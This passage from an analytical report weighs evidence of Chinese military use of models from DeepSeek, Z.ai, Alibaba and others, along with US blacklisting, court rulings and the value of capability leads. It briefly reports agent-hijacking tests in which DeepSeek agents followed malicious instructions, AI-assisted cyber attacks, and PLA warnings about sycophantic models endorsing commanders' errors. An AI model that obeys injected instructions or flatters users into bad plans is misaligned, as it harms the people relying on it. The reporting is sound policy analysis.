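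The documents about Z.ai's models are more specific but show less involvement by the developer. In October 2024, a military buyer asked for GLM models that could run on an office network and be adapted for local use. By then, Z.ai had released the weights of some GLM models but kept its flagship closed. The buyer could have installed an open version without Z.ai's help, but would have needed the company's cooperation to install a closed one.

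In the same month, a research academy belonging to NORINCO applied for a patent on a military intelligence model based on ChatGLM, an early open family from Z.ai and Tsinghua University. According to Haver, engineers would collect reports from human sources, intercepted signals, maps, satellite images, public material and technical data on weapons, then turn them into nine datasets. They would use these to adapt ChatGLM and to keep a searchable store of current intelligence for it to draw on. The academy received the patent in May 2025. It could have done this with downloaded weights, without the developers' help, and a patent does not show that anyone built the system.

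### Alibaba, iFlytek and other developers

McFaul and Bresnick have reviewed military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. One came from the PLA laboratory that wanted 16 Nvidia H100s in May 2025. It planned to use them with models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Both names match models that anyone could download at the time.

A model's label can be misleading about its origin, and the first name is probably an example. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released alongside R1 was Meta's Llama, further trained on R1's answers. The laboratory very likely meant that model, in which case its "DeepSeek" model was built on an American one.

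Alibaba's Qwen appears more often in the requests from 2026. In January, a military buyer preparing an "intelligent command information system" asked for servers that would let programmers use both Qwen and DeepSeek. In May, another buyer asked for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models to run on an internal network with no internet access, so staff could write software and build AI agents with them. A buyer that lists four competing model families probably has no special arrangement with any of their developers. Because the network is isolated, the developers could not see how the military used their models.

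These requests show demand for Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax models, whether downloaded or integrated. McFaul and Bresnick go further, writing that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models. That may well be true, but they acknowledge that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption.

iFlytek's case is different because it does not publish the weights of its main Spark models. A military unit would normally have to get these models from iFlytek or a licensed partner, so a completed purchase would be good evidence of iFlytek's support. The published requests do not establish that such a purchase took place. Contracts won by iFlytek Digital do not establish it either, because iFlytek gave up control of that company in 2021. iFlytek is also not among the leading developers, so even a proven contract would do little to support a claim about near-frontier AI.

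A 2024 patent application from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences lists Baidu's Ernie models, but this is weak evidence that the academy used them. The application also lists Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released to the public. The inventors were evidently naming models that could play a role in their design, whether or not they had used them.

### American models in Chinese military research

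Chinese military researchers were adapting American models before DeepSeek became popular. In 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence that they had built on Meta's Llama 13B. They reported that it performed about 90% as well as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* notes that they did not say how they had tested it or whether anyone had used it in the field. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes other cases.

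The contractor DataExa, whose reported customers include the PLA Army, the Navy and regional commands, built its Tianji military model with a platform that combined ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. A single military product can therefore contain models from several developers without any of them knowing.

Meta's licence prohibited military use, and nobody concludes from ChatBIT that Meta worked with the PLA. The same standard should apply to DeepSeek, whose original licence for V3 also ruled out military use, though the MIT licence it chose for R1 does not. DeepSeek is still more likely than Meta to have worked with the PLA, because a Chinese company can legally sell to the PLA and would find it hard to refuse, while Meta would have every reason to refuse. But the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models does not make collaboration any more likely.

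Even the use of a closed model does not prove that its developer agreed. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of them first collected by Jamestown. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber warfare unit in Beijing, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code. They then trained a domestic model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media.

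OpenAI and Anthropic ran those models on servers they controlled or rented, so they literally provided a service to military-linked researchers. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and there is no sign that either company knew who the users were. Evidence of support therefore has to show that the developer knew its customer.

A research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC asked for a tool based on an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that the institute probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but it could equally have meant a Chinese model, because many developers, including DeepSeek, let customers connect to their models through an interface in OpenAI's format.

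### A cyber range, from tender to degree of involvement

In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". McFaul and Bresnick identify it as a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. The supplier had to integrate the system with "DeepSeek and other large models", and the required functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

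The buyer and the functions show that a PLA unit wanted to use a leading Chinese model in training for offensive cyber work. The task is realistic, since the House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model with a Chinese-made tool to break into several South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026. But a range is for practice, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the Chinese military used DeepSeek.

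The notice does not require DeepSeek's participation. By March 2025 anyone could download V3 and R1, so a security contractor could have connected either model to the range. The words "and other large models" also suggest the unit did not see DeepSeek as the only possible source.

The next step is to look for an award with the same Chinese project title and buyer. The case would count as integration if a security contractor won, and as support or custom work if the winner was DeepSeek, whose full legal name is 杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司. Without an award, the notice shows only that the buyer wanted the model, not that it downloaded it.

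The House report cites a notice dated 10 July in which a buyer also requested DeepSeek for a military cyber range, using the same two phrases about attack and penetration. This could be a second range, a later stage of the Anhui project or a new attempt to find a supplier. Until someone compares the buyers and project numbers, it is safest to treat the two notices as possibly the same project, to avoid counting it twice.

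Haver traced a different project further. In November 2024, a body that was probably part of the PLA published a tender for a generative AI system to detect early signs of infectious disease online. The Beijing company Zhongke Wenge ranked first in the results, which were published in December. Zhongke Wenge develops its own language models, so this may be a case of a developer working directly for the military. It is not one of the leading developers, but equivalent evidence about DeepSeek or Z.ai could look similar.

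### What the models do, and what is in service

Military bodies have requested language models for everything from paperwork to drone control, but the evidence that they use them is uneven.

| Task | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, finding key facts and drafting documents | DeepSeek system that would also analyse flight paths and compare images (McFaul and Bresnick) | Requested in August 2025 |
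| Intelligence from public sources | TRS's DeepSeek-based model (Haver) | Supplied, by the seller's account |
| Medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen on local servers (IANS) | Requested |
| Aircraft research | A design team at the state aircraft maker AVIC in Shenyang (Jamestown Foundation) | In use, according to a senior engineer |
| Battle planning | DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University (Taipei Times) | Research claim that Reuters could not verify |
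| Drone swarms | Beihang University's use of DeepSeek against drones and light aircraft (Taipei Times) | Patent filing |
| Command of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek-based control system (McFaul and Bresnick) | Requested |
| Psychological operations | DeepSeek model for "psychological attack" and propaganda (McFaul and Bresnick) | Requested |

The best evidence of actual use concerns office and research work, some of which is militarily important. The engineer in Shenyang, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, praised DeepSeek for offering new methods of aeronautical research. But he did not work for the PLA, and helping a designer with research is very different from choosing targets.

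The claims about combat are harder to believe as stated. The researchers in Xi'an said their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. At more than 200 scenarios a second, a language model would need a large cluster to reason about each one at any length, so conventional simulation software may have done most of the computation. The speed also does not show whether the assessments were right.

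Some military papers propose running DeepSeek on drones. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which is more than eight H100 chips can hold. A drone would have to carry a far smaller model or send its data to a server, and jamming could cut the link. According to the Jamestown Foundation, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy recognised that R1 was too big for small platforms and recommended the "more compact" V3. But R1 is built on V3 and has the same number of parameters. The experts may have meant a smaller distilled version or misunderstood the models.

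Military researchers have often prepared image-recognition models for drones, rather than language models. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which NUDT researchers shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Both teams used distillation, but recognising objects in pictures does not require a frontier language model, and neither project is evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba supplies the army.

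Chinese military researchers have doubts about language models. Jamestown reports that some found V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes reported variable response times, results that were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to be statistically convincing. Cheung and Lau say some pilot projects are under way, but no public source reports how well any of these models has performed in regular military service.

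## What a place on a US government blacklist proves

Of the eight leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", and the Commerce Department has put Z.ai on its Entity List. A company can meet the legal tests for either list without ever having signed a military contract, so a listing alone doesn't prove that a company supplies the army, though people often cite it as proof.

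### The legal tests

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Secretary of Defense to list every Chinese military company that operates directly or indirectly in the United States. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the current definition in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). A company can meet it in either of two ways.

One way a company can qualify is if a Chinese state body owns or controls it, or if it is "affiliated with, or in an official or unofficial capacity acting as an agent of" such a body. These bodies include the PLA, the police and the Ministry of State Security. They also include the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates China's internet companies, and SASAC, the commission that oversees state-owned companies. Congress added affiliation as a ground in December 2024, and the law defines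 it as "close formal or informal association".

The other way is to be a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". A company can count as a contributor if it has a licence for military production, has links with MIIT, has premises in a military-civil fusion zone, or receives state aid through a science programme connected with military planning. The Pentagon does not have to show that the company sold anything to the army.

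The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it. Officials can add any organisation if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that it is acting, or might act, against American security or foreign policy. The reason does not have to be military. In 2019 the Commerce Department added iFlytek and SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang.

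| | Section 1260H list | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense or his deputy | A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury |
| What the public sees | Names and a brief justification; the evidence can be secret | Names and a brief justification; the evidence can be secret |
| Main consequence | The Pentagon cannot give the company contracts | Suppliers need a licence to send it American goods, software or technology |
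| How a company can object | Ask the Pentagon to reconsider, or sue | Ask the committee to reconsider; Congress has largely ruled out ordinary court review |

A 1260H listing restricts Pentagon contracting but does not stop American companies from doing business with the listed firm. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) expected this ban to have little immediate effect, given which companies were on the list. From 2027 the ban will also cover buying listed companies' products through third parties. The Pentagon also may not hire a contractor whose lobbyists represent a listed company.

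The indirect effects can be larger. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, warned that a listed company is more likely to later face restrictions on American investment. WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-research company, lost customers and suppliers within weeks of its listing in June.

### The list of June 2026

The Pentagon had decided long before June that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the electric-car maker, belonged on the list. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg reportedly told Congress this in a letter dated 7 October 2025. On 13 February 2026, the Pentagon released a new list that included them, then had it withdrawn about an hour later.

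A nearly identical list appeared on 8 June. According to DLA Piper (2026), the only notable difference was that it restored the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, which the February version had dropped. SpaceWar's *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*, an AFP report, notes that the Pentagon never explained the withdrawal and that the June list came weeks after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. The delay may have had more to do with diplomacy than with evidence, so the date of a listing doesn't reliably show when a company's military ties began or when officials learned of them.

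The June list has 188 entries, according to Stan (2026), in *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Many are subsidiaries, so the number of separate corporate groups is smaller. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. The official notice, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), gives these grounds for some of the best-known companies, with the state electronics group CETC added here for comparison:

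| Company | Relationship with state bodies | Why it counts as a contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirect affiliation with SASAC | Affiliation with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirect affiliation with the PLA | No such finding |
| BYD | Direct and indirect affiliation with SASAC; indirect affiliation with MIIT | Affiliation with MIIT; link to a military-civil fusion zone |
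| Unitree (robots) | Indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with it | State aid through its status as a "Little Giant", an official label for promising specialised firms |
| CETC | Direct ownership and control by SASAC; affiliation with MIIT, the PLA and SASTIND, the defence-industry regulator | Affiliation with MIIT, SASTIND and the PLA |

The entries for Alibaba and Baidu are identical apart from the names. Neither entry mentions AI, a contract or a military unit, or explains what the affiliation consists of. The Pentagon has some reason to treat MIIT as more than a civilian ministry, because SASTIND is part of it. But MIIT also regulates ordinary internet businesses, so "affiliation with MIIT" could describe anything from weapons research to a civilian technology programme.

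The published grounds can also leave out more relevant evidence. Nine members of Congress who asked the Pentagon to expand the list pointed out that Chinese troops had used a rifle-carrying Unitree robot dog in a 2024 exercise (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The Pentagon's entry for Unitree doesn't mention the robot dog. A vague justification therefore doesn't rule out a military connection, though the exercise doesn't show who sold the robot to the army.

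The Pentagon's published findings on Alibaba and Baidu are that they have links with civilian state bodies, which the law treats as sufficient for listing. These findings are narrower than the Pentagon's presentation of the list, which is that the companies on it aid China's military. The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026) reported the broader claim, saying the United States had now declared that three of China's AI champions aid the Chinese military.

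### The companies' replies and Alibaba's lawsuit

Baidu called the suggestion that it was a military company "entirely baseless". Alibaba called its listing a mistake and said it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy". According to The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026), Beijing called the expanded list "discriminatory".

These replies reject the label but don't settle whether the army is a customer. Alibaba added in its June lawsuit that no board member had any military affiliation and that its products were built for retail, logistics and business computing, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). A company could truthfully say all this and still sell cloud services to a military hospital or a PLA office. A statement that Alibaba had never sold anything to the PLA,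 directly or through a contractor, would be more informative and easier to check.

Alibaba has won a partial victory in court. In July, Judge Eumi Lee temporarily ordered the Pentagon not to apply the lobbying restriction to Alibaba (Fortune, 2026). On 26 October a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the same restriction. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists after the listing, according to a source cited in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). The injunction lets the company keep lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors, but it leaves Alibaba on the list and doesn't decide whether the company has military ties. Alibaba was still challenging the listing itself in late October.

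### The White House memo about Alibaba

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported a more serious accusation against Alibaba. A White House memo alleged that the company helped the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba provided AI services and gave the authorities access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and its employees passed on information about software flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about.

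If the allegation about AI services is true, it would be good evidence for the military claim. But the newspaper could not verify the memo's allegations, and it published no contract, technical record or other document with its report that outsiders could check. Alibaba called the claims nonsense.

The Pentagon's June listing of Alibaba does not corroborate the memo, because the Pentagon did not repeat the memo's allegations in its notice. It cited only Alibaba's affiliations with SASAC and MIIT. It could have cited an affiliation with the PLA, as it did for Tencent, or with the Ministry of State Security, as it did for the security company Qihoo 360. Officials may have kept stronger evidence in the classified version of the list, which goes to Congress, or they may have doubted that they could defend the memo's claims in court.

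### Z.ai on the Entity List, and the developers the Pentagon left out

The Commerce Department added Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, and several subsidiaries to the Entity List in January 2025. The department said they had helped modernise China's military by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

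The accusation is that the company's work helped the armed forces, which is closer to the military claim than the Pentagon's grounds for listing Alibaba. But the published justification named no military customer, product or contract. The congressional report of visits by a PLA cyber unit to Z.ai's headquarters is more specific, and the most recent visit it describes took place 19 months after the listing.

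The Pentagon's June list does not include Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. DeepSeek's absence is the most striking, because PLA buyers request its models most often. In December 2025, Moolenaar and the other members of Congress had asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek. Their evidence about the military was the anonymous State Department allegation, and they also cited Chinese police forces' use of DeepSeek's models. The June list included several other companies named in their letter, among them Unitree and WuXi AppTec.

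The Pentagon has not said why it left DeepSeek off the list. It may have found the evidence too weak, or decided that DeepSeek does not operate in the United States in the sense the law requires. That requirement can keep even an obvious military supplier off the list. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the Pentagon removed ten entities in June because they did not operate in the United States. Two of them, GLARUN Technology and Anhui Sun Create Electronics, are radar makers in the CETC group. A company's absence from the list therefore does not show that it has no military business.

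### What judges have demanded

WuXi AppTec sued the Pentagon in June and won a preliminary injunction on 7 August. The company saw the reasoning behind its listing only after it sued, when the government had to produce parts of an internal report. The report gave three grounds:

- SASAC indirectly owned part of WuXi, because a fund linked to the state aircraft maker AVIC held a 5.32% stake.
- WuXi was affiliated with SASTIND, because it had allegedly carried out five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that SASTIND supervises.
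- WuXi was affiliated with the PLA, because a subsidiary had carried out one study with the PLA General Hospital.

The Pentagon argued that any one of these grounds was enough. The court found all three factually deficient, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). The plainest error concerned the stake. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) explains that the Pentagon had confused the share of the fund's money invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi that the fund owned. For example, a $100 million fund that puts 5.32% of its money into a $50 billion company owns about 0.01% of that company.

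WuXi won a preliminary ruling even though the Pentagon needs only evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate", and courts are especially deferential on national security. The court found only that WuXi was likely to win the case. In November the Pentagon removed the company from the list but reserved the right to add it again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*.

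The drone maker DJI lost most of its appeal a week after WuXi's victory. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the Pentagon had enough evidence that DJI knowingly received aid through a programme connected with military planning. The evidence was largely a news article. It reported that China's main economic planning agency had recognised DJI as a National Enterprise Technology Center, and that such centres enjoyed tax breaks and subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan ($700,000 to $2.1 million). DJI said it had never received any aid through this status, but the court accepted the Pentagon's inference that it had.

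DJI was one of 1,636 companies and institutions with that status. DJI argued that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had it too, and that the Pentagon should have explained why it had not listed them. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. A listing is therefore weak evidence of how a company compares with others that the Pentagon has not examined.

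DJI did win on one point. The Pentagon had also found that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, which is the finding most relevant to military supply. The Pentagon blacked out everything in that section of its public report except the heading, and the lower court upheld the finding using evidence from elsewhere in the report. The appeals court ruled that judges must assess the reasons the Pentagon actually gave, and sent the question back to the lower court, which may examine the secret version.

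Four days later, the same court ruled for Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let the company reply before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected this error. If companies can answer the evidence before they are listed, the Pentagon should make fewer mistakes like the one about WuXi's ownership.

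The phone maker Xiaomi won an earlier case in 2021, under an older law. The Pentagon had relied mainly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. The judge interpreted "affiliated" to require common ownership or control, a stricter standard than today's "close formal or informal association". Moolenaar and his colleagues now want Xiaomi back on the list, partly because a Xiaomi-linked researcher wrote a medical study with staff of the PLA General Hospital. That study resembles the evidence that failed against WuXi.

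### Weighing a listing against a contract

An entry on the 1260H list usually names only a type of relationship, and the Pentagon can defend it in court with evidence as weak as a news article about a subsidy programme. One award notice naming Alibaba as the supplier of a Qwen model would therefore be stronger evidence for the military claim than Alibaba's place on the list.

How strongly a listing suggests military sales depends on its stated ground. Ownership by an arms maker, a military production licence or a direct affiliation with the PLA makes such sales more likely. An indirect affiliation with SASAC or MIIT is very little evidence of them, because so many large Chinese companies deal with state firms and regulators. Secret evidence could justify more confidence than the published grounds, but the WuXi case shows that the Pentagon's internal reasoning can also be worse than its one-sentence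 justification suggests.

Listings are more useful for deciding which companies to investigate. Of the three listed AI developers' entries, Tencent's gives the strongest reason to search procurement records, because it is the only one that mentions the PLA.

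## Whether a lag of months matters to an army, and what military contracts give an AI developer

Some people argue that models eight months behind the American frontier can't do much for an army. Whether that is right depends on how much capability military tasks need. Others treat a military contract as a sign that the company holding it is a frontier rival, an inference that depends on how much a contract helps the company build a model.

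### Judging models by what they can do

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that Washington should judge Chinese models by what they can do instead of by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese model that could run a cyber campaign on its own would threaten the United States even if an American model could run a better one. Remler adds that rankings encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks, and that they don't show what Chinese models can now do.

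The main evidence about conventional military use comes from two software engineering tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, the leading Chinese models solved about 50% of the problems, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than 55%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, China's GLM-5 scored 56%, between GPT-5.2 at 54% and Opus 4.6 at 65%. Remler concludes that Chinese models were already good enough for some intelligence analysis and planning, but not for wider military use. The models suit tasks done before or after the fighting, such as combining intelligence reports, preparing lists of targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage.

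Claude reportedly helped American forces with targeting in the 2026 war with Iran, when the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By that summer, anyone could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that CAISI found similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, an American model released shortly before the war. The PLA would still have needed the sensors, software and trained staff to use such a model for targeting.

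Software tests are indirect evidence of military value, and Remler reads them inconsistently, later writing that the SWE-Bench Pro scores suggest Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the tasks rather than half. Remler also acknowledges that a full assessment of the PLA's use of AI probably requires classified information. The forecast about cyber operations has held up better. Remler wrote in June that Chinese models might carry out non-trivial attacks without human guidance at some point in 2026, and in August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has completed several simulated multi-stage attacks.

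The absolute argument is most convincing for tasks with a fixed standard. Once a model can translate a document or plan a supply route well enough, a better American model doesn't make it less useful.

### Where a lead counts

A lead matters more when the two sides' systems act against each other. Suppose American models can find a certain software flaw L months before Chinese models can, and defenders on either side need P months to repair a flaw after finding it. Chinese attackers who rely on their own models can then exploit the flaw in American networks for P − L months, or not at all if P is less than L. American attackers can exploit it in Chinese networks for L + P months.

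If Chinese models lag by eight months and repairs take three, the American network is never exposed, while the Chinese one is exposed for 11 months. If repairs take a year, the American network is exposed for four months. NIST estimated a lag of only four months for cyber security, and with year-long repairs that would leave the American network exposed for eight months.

This calculation leaves out flaws that people find without AI, and attackers who study a published patch to find the flaw it fixed. It also assumes that American defenders use their lead to search their own systems. Still, it shows why a lead that makes little difference to translation can matter a great deal in cyber operations. Jamming and drone combat are similar contests, though they depend less on language models.

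Remler accepts that a wider American lead would reduce some risks but says it would eliminate none. An attacker may need only one success, and hackers might prefer a less capable model that they control. Anthropic documented an almost fully automated cyber campaign in which a group that was probably Chinese used Claude. Anthropic could see what its model was doing and cut off access, but no American company could do that to a Chinese model running on the attackers' own servers.

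Chinese models also have weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. CAISI found in hijacking tests that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Remler treats this as a danger to foreign customers, but a PLA unit using the same agents would face the same risk.

### Sorting documents and defending a network

Document triage means sorting through a large collection, such as intercepted messages, to find the items a person should read. Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had probably already bought generative AI for intelligence work, which commonly includes triage.

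Suppose a unit has 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are important, and its analysts have time to read 5,000. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 of the important ones. A good model might include 900 of the important ones in the 5,000 it selects for them, and a model from eight months later might include 950. The unit gains 850 important documents by using the older model and only another 50 by waiting for the newer one. These numbers are invented, but waiting will add comparatively little whenever an older model can already do most of a task.

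The lead matters more if the model also writes the intelligence report, because analysts may not notice when it makes up facts. MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* describes a paper from the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter. The institute's engineers warned in June 2026 that language models invent aircraft specifications and get radar parameters wrong, but they did not conclude that the models were useless for intelligence.

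In autonomous cyber defence, a model watches a network, decides whether unusual activity is an attack, and isolates machines or repairs software without waiting for a person. The standard it has to meet rises whenever the attackers get a better model. As in other long tasks, small differences in reliability compound. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has a 37% chance of stopping 100 independent attempts in a row, while one that stops 97% has a 5% chance.

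Real attempts are not independent, and a network with several layers of protection can survive a mistake. But with an eight-month lag, the triage unit would lose a few documents, whereas an attacker could get into the network. The defending model can also do harm by mistaking normal traffic for an attack and cutting off a headquarters during a battle.

### What else limits military value

Chinese military writers have long doubted that their forces could make good use of AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed the obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and defence industry researchers wrote 16. The writers worried about collecting and managing military data, keeping networks secure, communicating during intense fighting, and testing systems well enough to trust them. Nearly all the articles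 predate ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence about today's language models. However, a better model would not solve problems such as jammed radio links or missing sonar recordings.

Purges may have made the data problem worse. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what leaders want to hear, and that AI systems using those reports will repeat the errors. The Central Military Commission warned in late 2025 against "fabricated training results". Lim searched the military's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and found that it often discussed data quality and false reporting but never linked the purges to the data that military AI would use. The omission may only mean that its editors could not print such criticism.

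This problem mainly affects systems that advise commanders using reports on supplies, personnel or combat readiness. Lim notes that a system that recognises submarines from sonar recordings is much less exposed, because its main inputs don't include readiness reports that officers may have exaggerated.

Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, describe related weaknesses, including falsified training certificates and maintenance records. They also expect the PLA to struggle with targets it has not planned for, and to make decisions more slowly because it pairs each commander with a political commissar. They deliberately looked for weaknesses, so theirs is not a balanced estimate of Chinese strength, but they drew on interviews with people from six places who had dealt with the PLA directly.

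The PLA's official position also limits how much it could delegate to a model. Lim counted 45 *PLA Daily* articles in 2018 that gave the human commander final authority over AI, and 153 in 2025. Most of the increase comes from greater coverage of AI in general, since the share of AI articles taking this position rose only from 4.7% to 6.1%. If units follow this rule, it will restrict autonomous cyber defence much more than document triage. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that the newspaper has also warned about models that endorse users' errors to please them. A commander could become more confident in a bad plan after consulting such a model.

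The Department of War's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, describes a large gap between Chinese AI models and the AI in Chinese weapons. It says that Chinese language models came closer to American ones in 2024, but that the AI features Chinese arms makers advertised with new weapons that year were either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. Their unmanned systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, steer them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The PLA was still working out its doctrine for AI-enabled war.

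The Pentagon has little reason to play down the Chinese threat, which makes these remarks more credible. But they describe 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and the PLA may have progressed considerably since then.

Remler calls the remaining obstacles engineering and bureaucratic problems, not fundamental limits. American forces face many of them too, so the gap between the AI in use on each side also depends on how quickly each army adopts new models:

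military gap = model lag + Chinese adoption delay − American adoption delay.

If Chinese models lag American ones by eight months, a Chinese unit that takes four months to adopt a model and an American unit that takes 12 would be using equally advanced models. The few known dates do not show that China has such an advantage in adoption speed. A PLA unit requested DeepSeek for a cyber range two months after R1 came out, but that is the date of a request, not of a working system. The Pentagon began offering Google's models to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs*. That was about five months after it announced its agreement with Google.

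### What a contract is worth to a developer

Published Chinese military contracts are tiny compared with the cost of frontier AI. According to the prospectus for its January 2026 share sale in Hong Kong, Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024 and spent about 2.2 billion yuan ($305 million) on research and development, most of it on computing power. By comparison, the average AI contract that the PLA gave to private and other nontraditional vendors in 2023 and 2024 was worth $170,048 (see table).

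| Amount | Value | Average PLA contract as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's revenue, 2024 | $43 million | 0.4% |
| Z.ai's research and development, 2024 | $305 million | 0.06% |
| DeepSeek's estimated computing power, at about $40,000 per B300 | $1.4 billion | 0.01% |

Z.ai would have needed about 1,800 average-sized contracts to pay for one year of research. That is more than twice the 764 contracts that CSET counted over two years for all nontraditional vendors that won more than once. There is no public evidence that Z.ai won any of these contracts.

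Investors provide much more money than military contracts do. Z.ai's share sale raised about $560 million, slightly more than the published value of all the AI contracts CSET found for those two years. Civilian parts of the state also matter more than the army's published contracts. Remler notes that Z.ai earns much of its revenue from state-owned companies.

Secret contracts could be larger. One worth 100 times the average would have brought in $17 million, almost 40% of Z.ai's revenue in 2024 but less than 6% of its research spending. That much could matter a great deal to the company's finances but would not pay for a frontier model.

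### What the army could offer besides money

Military data would be valuable for military tasks. Sonar recordings could help a model recognise submarines, and records of real intrusions could help it attack or defend networks. This data would do little for the model's general ability in mathematics, science or office work, and secrecy rules would probably keep most of it out of a model the company sells to the public.

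Computing power would be more useful, since Chinese developers are short of it. But NUDT's $55 million cluster would equal at most about 5% of DeepSeek's estimated computing power, even if each of its 474 servers had eight chips as fast as Nvidia's H100. The true figure is probably lower, because the price is too low for that many H100s. A civilian agency could also subsidise a developer's computing power without involving the army.

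A company that helps the army might gain political protection, easier access to scarce Chinese chips or an advantage in winning other state business. It might also attract American sanctions, such as being placed on the Entity List, as Z.ai was. A developer that relies on foreign chips could easily lose more money from being cut off from them than it earns from an average military contract.

Military work also takes staff away from research. Engineers have to adapt the model to isolated networks, write documents for the buyer and sometimes obtain security clearance. If an average contract took ten engineers six months, it would bring in about $34,000 per engineer-year, well below what leading AI developers pay. Integrators can make money on such contracts because they adapt one existing model for many customers, but a frontier developer usually has better uses for its best people.

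### The Pentagon's agreements with American developers

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are each capped at $200 million, more than a thousand times the average Chinese contract. But $200 million would buy only about 5,000 B300 chips, equivalent to 0.3% of OpenAI's estimated computing power.

The Pentagon may also pay far less. When it announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million and expected the work to finish by July 2026. The agreement should have ended by now, unless the Pentagon extended it.

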